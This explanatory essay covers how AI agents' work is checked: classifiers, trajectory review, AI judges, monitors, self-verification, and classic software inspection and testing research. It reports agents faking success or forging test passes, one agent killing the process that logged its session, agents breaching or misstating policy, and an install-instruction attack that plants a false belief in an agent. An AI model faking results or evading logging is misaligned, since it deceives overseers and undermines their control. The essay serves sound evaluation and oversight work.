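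The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. It could favour auto mode even if auto mode were no safer. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones. There would then be about six harmful sessions in manual mode (6.3% of 100) and about seven in auto mode (2.4% of 300). Anthropic does not publish the real flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

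### Harm that no single action reveals

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100, and the agent refunds a $240 order in three payments of $80. A check on each payment separately would approve all three. A check that keeps a running total for the order would stop the second payment, but the first would already have gone out.

Models that check each action can also miss risk that builds up over several steps. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a model that inspects each tool call before it runs, and 17.5% of the unsafe cases it missed involved this kind of risk. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) argues that a defence has to take the earlier part of the run into account, because actions that are plausible individually can add up to an unsafe result. Claude Code's classifier receives the agent's earlier calls, but these can't show what the agent will do next, so the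 first step of a harmful series may still look innocent.

A valid action can also be based on a false premise. In the refund run, the call had the right order, amount and card, and the customer had asked for the money. A classifier that looks for unauthorised actions would be unlikely to flag it.

Withholding tool results from the classifier makes it harder to catch actions based on invented details. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a list from one it made up.

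Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, gives an example of an attacker creating a false belief in an agent. The instructions for a software package include a command that is supposed to download model files before the tests are run, but it actually installs a malicious program that steals data. The agent sees the command as an ordinary step in setting up the tests, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against it.

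A checker is more likely to catch an error if the harness gives it facts that do not come through the agent. Claude Code now gives the classifier the current state of the code repository before running a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before code leaves the machine. The shop's harness could look up the delivery date and the current policy and attach both to each refund request, whether a rule, a clerk or a model checks it.

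## Reviewing the result after the run

After a run, reviewers can examine what the agent did, so they can find errors that nobody had thought to forbid. For example, if an agent issues three $80 refunds, the first looks acceptable when it is made. Once the run is over, a reviewer can add up all three and see that the agent refunded $240 without a manager's approval.

Rahman and colleagues found one such error. They listed 88 types of mistake before classifying those in their runs, but some mistakes fitted none of the types. By reading the runs, they discovered agents that faked success with placeholder solutions, simulated results or forged test passes. The fakes were most common in open-ended, science-style tasks, which had no automatic test to expose them. The audit also found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. In one case, the agent killed the process that was recording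 its session. A keyword search of the commands missed 77% of these actions, so a rule that blocked the same keywords in advance would have missed the same ones.

A reviewer can examine the final state, the agent's own report or the whole trajectory. Each needs a different oracle.

| What the reviewer examines | Oracle needed | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Final state: records, files, test results | The correct final state, or tests that describe it | False statements to the user, missing consent, harm outside the records compared |
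| The agent's report | The trajectory or the changed records | Anything the agent left out |
| The trajectory | Rules for doing the task, and the facts needed to apply them | Errors that only outside information would expose |

In the refund run, comparing the result with the correct final state would expose the mistake, but someone would first have to work out that order 4417 should not get a refund. The agent's message that it had refunded $89 would be true. The trajectory would look sound to any reviewer who didn't know about the 30-day rule.

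### Right result, wrong conduct

A run that ends in the right state but broke a rule or did harm on the way is a *corrupt success*. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how common these are in the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. Agents built on three models attempted each task four times, while another model played the customer. The benchmark grades runs largely by the final state of a database. GPT-5 then read every transcript, together with the company's policy and the expected result, and judged whether the agent had:

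1. followed the policy in its actions
2. described the policy correctly
3. done what it claimed to have done
4. reported data correctly
5. respected the customer's wishes
6. answered the customer's questions

The stricter score is U × I₁ × … × I₆, where U is the benchmark's verdict and I₁ to I₆ are the six judgments. Each is either 1 or 0, so a single violation turns a success into a failure.

| Agent's model | Retail: success | Retail: success without violations | Retail: corrupt share of successes | Airline: success | Airline: success without violations | Airline: corrupt share of successes |
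|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral did better than Kimi in retail when scored only on the final state, but worse on the stricter score. GPT-5 solved 58% of the retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% on all four without any violation.

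Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand and confirmed 30 of GPT-5's 32. In the other two, the judge had attributed to the agent something the simulation did. In thirteen of the cases the agent breached policy, for example by offering unauthorised compensation or making a needless transfer to a human, and in eleven it misstated policy. The hand check covered only successes that the judge had flagged, so it measures false alarms but not missed violations.

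In one of GPT-5's cases, a customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The benchmark required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged, so the run got full marks. The colleague could have granted compensation based on a false statement that seemed to come from the company's records.

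An agent built on Kimi rebooked another customer onto the right flights but said one of them left at 5 p.m. when the tool result showed 11 p.m. The database was correct, but the customer would have waited six hours at the airport.

The expected final state can also be too narrow. In another run, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket and offered a new booking instead, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could book. The run counted as a success only because it ended early, since the benchmark treated any change to the database as a failure.

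### Trivial and serious violations

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that reviews an agent's trajectory against the agent's own instructions. A language model extracts explicit rules from the instructions and tool descriptions and predicts a plan for each task. Further model calls then compare each run with the rules and the plan. For the airline agent in τ²-bench, a benchmark similar to τ-bench, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps.

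AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had a perfect score. But 449 of the 723 violations it found in all of Claude's runs were messages that contained both text for the customer and a tool call. The instructions forbid this, but it rarely affects the customer. In 11 other instances, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of calling the calculator tool, and in the example Sharma and colleagues give, its sum was correct.

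In seven instances, agents built on o4-mini committed a much more serious violation by changing an account without verifying the customer's identity. These runs were not among the 58. The figure of 48 shows that agents often ignore their instructions without affecting the final state, but it doesn't show how many of Claude's runs with perfect scores included a violation as serious as this.

The review costs only about two cents and takes about 139 seconds per run, but someone has to deal with the results. Claude's runs produced about five violations each, so a company with 1,000 similar runs a day would receive about 5,000 alerts. Sharma and colleagues recommend grouping duplicates and ranking violations by severity.

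AgentPex also can't replace a check of the final state, because a conversation can look correct even when the database is wrong. When Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex's score for reply rules to predict which runs had failed, one threshold caught 48% of the failures.

A developer can make trajectories easier to review by having the environment keep its own record. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten websites that log every meaningful change, such as a search or the opening of an item's page. Each task has one correct target, so a program can identify where a failed run diverged from a successful one. Three small agents completed similar shares of the tasks (34% to 37%) but differed in where they failed. UI-TARS found the right item in 49% of runs and GUI-Owl in 43%, but after finding it, GUI-Owl finished the task more often (79% against 74%). A shop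 could log its refund system in the same way, but it would not have a known correct answer for every request.

### AI judges and long trajectories

Without such a record, someone has to read the log. To test whether AI models can do this, Rahman and colleagues gave 1,423 of the annotated runs to six models and asked them to identify the first mistake, if any, in each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result on software repairs, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 had the best on command-line tasks, at 32.3%. The table gives results for three of the models. Its last two columns cover the simpler question of whether a run contained any mistake, and the false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision figures.

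| Judge | Type of run | Exact first mistake found | Found within three steps | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software repair | 26.8% | 45.8% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Software repair | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software repair | 7.2% | 17.3% | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Command line | 29.9% | 53.2% | 97% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | Command line | 32.3% | 53.5% | 98% | 80% |
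| Claude Opus 4.6 | Command line | 24.6% | 41.9% | 92% | 51% |

A judge that misplaces the first mistake by three steps can still help a developer who reads the surrounding log. The human annotators sometimes disagreed about which mistake came first, so even an excellent judge would not match every label. The first mistake was easier to find in shorter runs. In the bioinformatics runs, which averaged about ten steps, GPT-5.5 found the exact first mistake in 63% of the 38 faulty runs.

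The judges were better at telling whether a run had gone wrong than at finding the mistake, but they still weren't very good at it. Rahman and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged runs that really had gone wrong. The best F1 score on command-line runs was 88%, but three-quarters of those runs contained a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 86%. On software repairs, flagging every run would have scored 68%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, with 70%.

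In ordinary use, a larger share of runs may be sound. If only 10 of 100 coding runs contained a mistake, and GPT-5.5 flagged runs at the same rates as it did on software repairs, it would flag about 8 of the 10 faulty runs and about 49 of the 90 sound ones.

### A small model trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues then trained a verifier for this task, called Scout, with 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest judges. They trained it on 1,904 runs in which each step was labeled correct or incorrect. Scout first learned to imitate written analyses that agreed with the labels. It then produced its own analyses and was rewarded according to how well they matched the labels.

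The reward had to allow for the fact that most steps are correct. Suppose a run has 30 steps, 3 of them wrong. A verifier that calls every step correct gets all 27 good steps right and none of the bad ones. The average of the two rates is 50%, a generous score for finding nothing. Rahman and colleagues multiply the rates instead:

step score = share of correct steps recognised × share of wrong steps recognised

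The lazy verifier now scores 1 × 0 = 0. A verifier that correctly labels 24 of the 27 correct steps and 2 of the 3 wrong ones scores 0.89 × 0.67, or about 0.59. This step score makes up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% is for a correct verdict on the whole run.

Scout located the first mistake in a run more accurately than the much larger judges, including in bioinformatics, a field absent from its training. It can also choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the attempts Scout picked passed 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro picked from the same attempts and 81.8% for a single attempt by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6.

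The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gain over a single attempt is seven or eight tasks. Most of Scout's training runs also came from command-line tasks, which probably helped. The gains elsewhere were smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the bioinformatics tasks.

Choosing among finished runs works only if the rejected runs have no lasting effects. A coding agent can make five attempts in five copies of a repository, but if the shop's agent attempted a refund five times on the live systems, it could pay the customer five times. The shop would have to run the attempts on a copy of its systems and carry out only the chosen one.

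### Agents that check their own work

An agent can also check its own result before it declares the task finished. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested how reliable these checks are. Ten models each attempted 89 command-line tasks three times, and the analysis of each run had three steps:

1. Three AI judges marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and recorded whether the agent's next checks exposed an error.
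2. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the official grader on the solution.
3. They compared the grader's verdict with the result of the agent's own checks.

Agents checked their solution in 99.5% of the runs that produced one, although the harness included no instruction to do so. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and when they indicated no error, the solution was correct just 51.5% of the time.

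| Model | First solutions that were correct | Recall of the agent's own checks | Solutions correct when no error appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% |

Of these four models, the weakest caught the largest share of its own errors, but so many of its solutions were wrong that the ones passing its check were still the most likely to be wrong. Out of 100 first solutions by GPT-5.5, about 49 are correct and 51 are wrong. Its checks find no fault with about 45 of the correct solutions and 26 of the wrong ones, so about 26 of the 71 solutions that pass are wrong. The stronger models may catch a smaller share of their errors because they probably avoid the obvious ones in the first place.

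The errors a check can catch depend on what the agent tests its work against. In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. Its first version was wrong, and the program that checks such proofs rejected it and identified the faulty line. The agent corrected the proof, and it passed. The proof checker's result did not depend on the agent's understanding of the task. An agent that misreads a task and writes its own test can repeat the misreading in the test. Similarly, if the refund agent looked up its own payment, it would confirm that $89 had gone to the right card.

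The work agents did after their first complete solution still improved the results. Across the ten models, the share of correct solutions rose from 32% to 57% by the end of the run, even though agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on how AI judges interpreted the logs. The best of the three judges was right 87% of the time on 20 runs with human-checked labels.

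Luo and colleagues also trained smaller models to check their work better. Usually, a student model learns from a stronger teacher's complete runs, so it sees only how to check the teacher's solutions. They instead had the student produce a solution and the teacher check and repair it, then trained the student only on the teacher's part of the run. This raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 46% to 63%, compared with 55% for training on complete teacher runs. Across the three student models, part of the gain came from better first solutions rather than better checking.

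### Reports tied to evidence

After a long run, a user may have only the agent's closing message and a log too long to read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second model, called a monitor, that picks out the decisions the user should verify and cites the evidence for each.

Before the monitor starts, ordinary code organises the record. In a log, the code groups each request with the agent's actions and response, sorts these groups by task, and links related tasks. In a code repository, it groups conditions, operations and results. Every piece of evidence keeps its original text and location, so the user can trace a reference back to the source.

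Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on three sets of 100 examples:

- *Missing requirements.* The researchers deleted conditions from a task description, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer covered.
- *Silent changes.* They altered five behaviours in each repository without making any existing test fail. In an illustrative case, a scoring program accepts similar answers instead of exact matches. The monitor had to find the changes.
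- *Real sessions.* They cut off logs of real coding sessions just before the user objected to something, and the monitor had to name the decision that most needed the user's attention.

The organised record helped monitors find evidence more than it helped them understand it. On the silent changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code rose from 0.46 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score for explaining the changes stayed at 0.60. In the real sessions, the eight monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases with the raw log and in 37% to 61% with the organised record.

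Monitors found the relevant evidence less often in longer logs. For three of the monitors, the average rate with the raw log fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Organising the record raised the rate in the longest third by 11 percentage points, so monitors still missed the evidence in nearly half of the sessions where a user would need the most help.

Every example in these comparisons contained something worth reporting, so the scores don't measure how often a monitor would bother users about harmless decisions. The researchers also kept only the silent changes that passed the tests, so these examples don't show how often tests miss a change in behaviour.

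Sun and colleagues also built the method into OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks. Codex disclosed the key problem in all five tasks with the method and in none without it. In one task, an apparent improvement came from validation data that had leaked into the training set, and Codex kept the original version. In another, a test of an online service had passed using a stored reply, and Codex reported that nobody had confirmed the live connection. The researchers adapted the tasks from problems already documented in similar work, so the five cases demonstrate the method but don't give a detection rate for ordinary use.

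## What software inspection and testing each catch

Reviewing an agent's plan or trajectory is a kind of reading, and grading the final state is a kind of testing. Since the 1970s, software engineers have compared reading a program with testing it as ways to find mistakes. In the most useful experiments, the researchers had a list of the faults in each program, so they could count the ones each method missed.

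### Fagan's inspections

The classic method for reading programs as a group comes from IBM. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), gives each participant a role. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, leads a team made up of the designer, the programmer who turns the design into code, and a tester. They inspect the design before anyone writes code. They inspect the code once it compiles cleanly, before anyone tests it. An inspection has five steps:

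1. *Overview.* The team learns what the design is for and how it fits together. Code inspections can usually skip this step.
2. *Preparation.* Each member studies the documents alone, along with a ranked list of the errors that recent inspections found.
3. *Inspection.* One member, usually the programmer, paraphrases the material aloud and covers every branch of the logic. The others ask questions, and the moderator records the type and severity of each error. Nobody hunts for solutions.
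4. *Rework.* The designer or programmer fixes the errors.
5. *Follow-up.* The moderator confirms every fix. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Sessions last two hours at most, because teams find fewer errors after that.

Fagan judges an inspection by its recall, which he calls "error detection efficiency". Because the true number of errors in a product is unknown, he calculates the share of all errors found so far that the inspection caught. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a COBOL program of 4,439 statements. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found 8 more, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none. The inspections therefore caught 38 of 46, which Fagan reports as 82%. In a systems programming case, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

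An error that everyone missed would not appear in either figure, so the true recall may be lower. The figures also don't show that reading beats testing, because the inspectors went first and testers might have found many of the same errors if they had started with the same program.

Fagan's data on part of an IBM operating system are more direct evidence about when to inspect. The design inspection saved 94 programmer hours per thousand lines of code, and the code inspection saved 51. A third inspection, held after the programmers had tested their own units, took 20 hours more than it saved.

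### Reading against running

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, report a fairer comparison, in which each method started with the same faulty programs. Their participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors. Everyone checked three programs, using a different method on each:

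- *Code reading.* The reader had the specification and the code but could not run the program. Readers worked out what each small piece did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification.
- *Functional testing.* The tester had the specification and could run the program but did not see the code. Testers divided the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and chose tests from each group and from the boundaries between them.
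- *Structural testing.* The tester had the code and wrote tests to execute every statement. Only then did the tester receive the specification and compare it with the program's output.

The study used four programs of 145 to 365 lines: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations and a database of references. The programs contained 34 faults, some left by the original programmers and some planted for the experiment.

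The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. Reading was the fastest method, at 3.3 faults an hour against 1.8 for either kind of testing. Readers also knew where each fault was, whereas a tester who sees a wrong output still has to find the cause. Most of the professionals had expected functional testing to work best.

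The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing did about equally well, and structural testing did worse. In the other, the three methods did not differ significantly.

The table gives the average share of each type of fault that participants found, with students and professionals combined.

| Type of fault | Faults in the programs | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
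|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: a wrong assumption about something outside the module | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Computation: a wrongly calculated value | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Control: the wrong path for some input | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Data: misuse of a data structure | 3 | 21% | 28% | 27% |
| Initialization: a wrong starting value | 2 | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Cosmetic: a clerical slip | 1 | 17% | 8% | 8% |

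Reading was significantly better than both kinds of testing on interface faults, and functional testing was significantly better than the other two methods on control faults. Reading's advantage may be narrower than it looks. Six of the 13 interface faults were in the list program, and in four of those the code behaves as if the list were one item shorter than it is. A reader who spotted that misunderstanding once could report four faults.

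When the programmer had left out code, structural testing found 39% of the omissions, compared with 56% for reading and 61% for functional testing. Aiming to execute every statement doesn't prompt a tester to look for missing ones. The two kinds of testing executed 97% of the statements on average, and a tester's coverage did not correlate with the faults they found. As Voas's model predicts, executing a faulty line often produces no visible failure.

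The professionals also overestimated their results, thinking they had found 75% of the faults when they had found about 50%. Readers' estimates followed their actual results fairly closely (a correlation of 0.79). Functional testers' estimates had no relationship to their results, so their confidence is a poor reason to stop testing.

### Whether the methods complement each other

Two experiments from the 1970s had produced conflicting results. According to Basili and Selby, Hetzel found code reading inferior to testing, while Myers found group reviews as effective as testing but more expensive. Both experiments used other reading methods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

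Kamsties and Lott later repeated Basili and Selby's experiment, as did Wood and colleagues. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller, 1997) also reports a replication, in which 47 students checked small C programs. Here the structural testers had to cover every branch, a stricter target than covering every statement. The three methods were about equally effective on their own and much more effective in combination.

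Juristo and Vegas then used Kamsties and Lott's materials for the experiments in *Functional testing, structural testing, and code reading* (2003), which focused on the type of fault each method detects. In *What do we know about defect detection methods*, Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) compared ten experiments and two case studies and found the results somewhat inconclusive. They advised inspecting requirements and designs and testing code, and thought the methods might complement each other because they find different defects.

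Basili and Selby's rates allow a rough estimate of what a combination would catch. Suppose a program has ten interface faults and ten control faults. A code reader would find about 9 of the 20, and a functional tester about 10. If whether one of them misses a fault is independent of whether the other does, the share that at least one of them finds is:

- interface faults: 1 − 0.53 × 0.69 ≈ 63%
- control faults: 1 − 0.57 × 0.33 ≈ 81%

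A code reader and a functional tester together would find about 14 of the 20 faults. By the same arithmetic, so would two code readers or two functional testers. The differences between fault types are too small to make a mixed pair clearly better than two people using the same technique.

The stronger argument for mixing methods concerns individual faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, start from the observation that some faults are harder for a given method than others. Let a be the chance that method A misses a particular fault, and b the chance that method B does. Averaged over all faults, the chance that both miss is

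mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if the same faults are hard for both methods to catch, and negative if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other.

Suppose there are two equally likely faults, and a reader misses one of them 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time, for an average miss rate of 50%. Two such readers working independently would both miss the fault (0.1² + 0.9²)/2, or 41%, of the time. This is higher than the 25% given by multiplying their average miss rates, because the fault that is hard for one is hard for the other. A tester with the opposite strengths also misses 50% on average, but the reader and the tester would both miss the fault only 9% of the time.

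When two people use the same method, the covariance is the variance of that method's miss rates, which can't be negative. Assuming independence therefore overstates how much a repeated check catches, including in the estimate above for two readers, unless every fault is equally hard to find. The estimate for a reader and a tester could be too high or too low.

Two checks that look different can still miss the same kinds of errors, as the people and the classifier did in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. To find out what a second check adds, a developer has to count the errors it catches that the first check missed.

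### Does a late fix cost more?

Advice to check early is often based on the cost of late repairs. *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections* cites a German company where a defect found in testing cost 14.5 times as much to correct as one found by inspection, and a defect found by a customer cost 68 times as much. According to Fagan, late rework costs 10 to 100 times as much as early rework.

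The best-known version of the claim that errors cost more to fix later is a curve in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. It shows the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before delivery for large projects, and much more gently for small ones. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, traced the evidence for the claim and found that almost every later citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. The curve combines data on large systems from the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The IBM source is Fagan's inspection paper. None of the four sources published the underlying data points, and two left it unclear whether "cost" meant working time or money.

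Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources, including those four, that drew on real projects. They also examined a later paper that listed nine "studies" of the effect. Of these, only Boehm's book contained real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

The effect is plausible because a one-sentence change to the requirements may affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. To see whether it occurs in practice, Menzies and colleagues analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded when each defect entered the product and when it was removed. The researchers estimated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a removal task, including the search, by the number of defects it removed. The table shows the median times in minutes.

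| Where the defect arose | Review in the same phase | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

None of these increases passed the researchers' statistical test, which also excluded small effects. One increase did pass among defects that arose in planning, where the time to resolve a defect rose from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 in a unit test. The slowest tenth of fixes did not take drastically longer in later phases either. For requirements defects, the 90th percentile of fix time rose from 42 minutes in review to 126 in system testing.

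These results rule out a general hundredfold rise during development, at least for projects like these, but not a modest one. Requirements defects took about two and a half times as long to resolve in integration testing as in review, and times varied so much that a real difference of that size could have failed to reach statistical significance.

Menzies and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap between Boehm's curve and the newer data. The effect may be a relic of punch-card programming, it may appear only in some projects or only in very large systems, or modern methods and tools may have reduced it by making changes easier. The projects they studied were mostly small, with a median length of two months or less.

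All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, which includes personal reviews and group inspections. Two of the researchers worked at the institute that developed it. Developers had removed 44% of the defects before coding began. The study therefore shows how much work late fixes took in projects that already checked early, but it can't show what would happen if a team stopped checking early.

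The data also end at delivery, so they leave out the harm a fault causes in use. For the refund agent, changing a 60-day window to 30 days takes a minute no matter when someone does it. But in the earlier example, the old page led to 30 wrong payments of $89 each per 1,000 requests, so every further 1,000 requests before the fix would cost the shop $2,670.

### The oracle problem

Running a program shows what it does, but someone still has to recognise when the result is wrong. Basili and Selby measured these two steps separately. The testers' inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, and the testers reported 70% of those. They missed the rest even though they could compare the output with the specification. One program printed the error message "word to long", and in 73% of that program's tests the misspelling appeared but the tester didn't report it. Some testers may have noticed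 it but thought it too trivial to mention.

Basili and Selby looked only at faults in the code. The specifications in their experiment were correct by definition, which made the oracle problem easier than usual.

Suppose the shop replaces the agent's judgment with a small program that still allows refunds for 60 days. The program would pass a test that it refunds an order delivered 20 days ago and a test that it refuses one delivered 70 days ago, because the result for each order is the same under the old and new policies. Only a test of an order delivered 31 to 60 days ago can expose the fault, and its writer must know about the new 30-day limit. A tester who relied on the old help page would expect a refund at 45 days and write a test that the faulty program passes and a corrected one fails.

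A partial oracle, a rule that any correct output must satisfy, can help when nobody knows the full answer. In Basili and Selby's list program, a faulty routine for reversing a list turned 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 3. A tester could have caught the fault without working out any correct output, because reversing a list twice should restore the original. This check would miss some faults, since a routine that did nothing would also pass.

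Inspectors also need an oracle, but they don't have to specify every expected result in advance. An inspector who reads "60 days" in the code can ask where the number came from. The question helps only if someone on the team knows the current policy or looks it up.

### From programs to agents

A fault in an ordinary program remains until someone changes the code. A tester who finds an input that triggers it can usually reproduce the failure, fix the fault, and confirm the repair with the same input. An agent, however, may make a mistake in one run and avoid it in the next, given the same task and instructions.

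In the τ-bench results from Cao and colleagues, the agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its attempts at the retail tasks and solved 58% of the tasks on all four attempts. The second figure would also be 79% if each task always had the same outcome, and 39% (0.79⁴) if every attempt had an independent 79% chance of success. So the agent failed some tasks fairly consistently and others partly by chance, although some of the variation between attempts probably came from the model that played the customer.

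One successful test run is weak evidence about an agent. If the agent pays a wrong refund in 10% of its runs on a given request, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. It takes 29 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Confirming a fix also takes many runs, because one good result after changing the instructions could easily be luck.

Rerunning an agent can also do damage. Basili and Selby's testers could run the text formatter repeatedly without affecting anyone, but the refund agent has to be tested on a copy of the shop's systems. Those tests would still miss errors that depend on differences between the copy and the real systems.

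Fagan's team could inspect every branch of a program before anyone ran it because the code already existed. An agent chooses many of its actions only during the run, so reviewers cannot read them beforehand. After the run, the trajectory is fixed, and several reviewers can read the same record and compare their findings.

Inspection and testing apply almost unchanged to the ordinary software around the model. If the harness compares each delivery date with the current refund window, the comparison should always give the same answer for the same inputs. A programmer can inspect the code and test it with orders delivered 30 and 31 days ago, provided someone has supplied the right policy.

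## What code review finds, and how well it works on agents' code

If a coding agent rewrites the shop's refund program, the new code doesn't issue any refunds until someone adds it to the live system. Code review happens before then, so the reviewer can read and run the finished code and still prevent most of the harm by rejecting it. Few of an agent's other actions allow this. A refund, for example, takes effect as soon as the agent issues it. Review also comes too late for anything the agent did while writing the code, such as deleting a file that had no copy.

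Developers usually propose a change as a *pull request*, which shows the lines they want to add and remove and explains why. A colleague comments, the author revises, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge the change into the shared code. Reviewers don't hold the kind of meeting Fagan prescribed, and often only one person reads the change.

### What human reviewers find

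Reviewers mostly find code that works but is hard to maintain. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 reviews by students. About three-quarters, including uninformative names, missing comments and functions in the wrong place, had no effect on what the program visibly did. Functional defects, which can make a program fail, made up about 20% of the defects found at the company and 13% of those found by students. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found a similar 75:25 split between maintainability and functional changes in more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two projects.

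The split is partly due to earlier testing by both the company's developers and the students, which removes some functional defects but no maintenance problems. It also doesn't show what share of the remaining functional defects the reviewers found, because nobody knew how many there were. The maintenance findings are useful too. In an experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, fixing errors took 36% longer in one system than in another that did the same thing but was easier to maintain.

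Developers expect review to find more bugs than it does. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% of each group named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But of the 570 review comments they classified, only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to working code. Most of the defect comments pointed out small errors of logic, such as a wrong condition, and five concerned security.

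Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to the difficulty of understanding someone else's change. Programmers said finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, and 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Reviewers often resolved their questions by talking to the author. When an agent wrote the change, the person who submitted it may not know the answers.

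One of Google's first employees introduced code review there mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 9 million changes at the company. The median change was 24 lines long, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. The researchers also asked 44 developers about a change they had recently submitted. All 44 considered review valuable in general, but only two said the comments on their change had found a bug.

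Finding two bugs in 44 changes may still justify the effort. Google's developers were committing about 20,000 changes every workday, so at that rate reviewers would find about 900 bugs a day. The real rate could easily be several times higher or lower, because this estimate is based on only two bugs.

### Large changes and busy reviewers

Reviewers seem to find less when they have more to read. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites two studies in which review was less effective on larger changes. It also quotes a developer who said that beyond 50 lines, "my brain doesn't have the capacity to do a good code review". At Google, the average number of comments peaked at 12.5 for changes of about 1,250 lines, or one comment per 100 lines.

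*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Of nine factors that differed between them, the number of directories the change touched was the best predictor of whether reviewers caught the defect. Their odds of catching it were lower when the change touched more directories (an odds ratio of 0.76), and higher when they spent longer on the review or had reviewed the same file before. General reviewing experience didn't help.

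*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research showing that reviewers' workload is associated with the quality of their reviews, and that modules reviewed by people without expertise in them tend to have more defects after release. These are correlations, and a difficult module might both lack experts and contain more bugs. Still, they give little reason to expect a busy reviewer to carefully read a long change to unfamiliar code, and agents can produce many such changes.

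### Passing the tests and passing review

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested whether project maintainers would accept agents' code. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which patches came from people.

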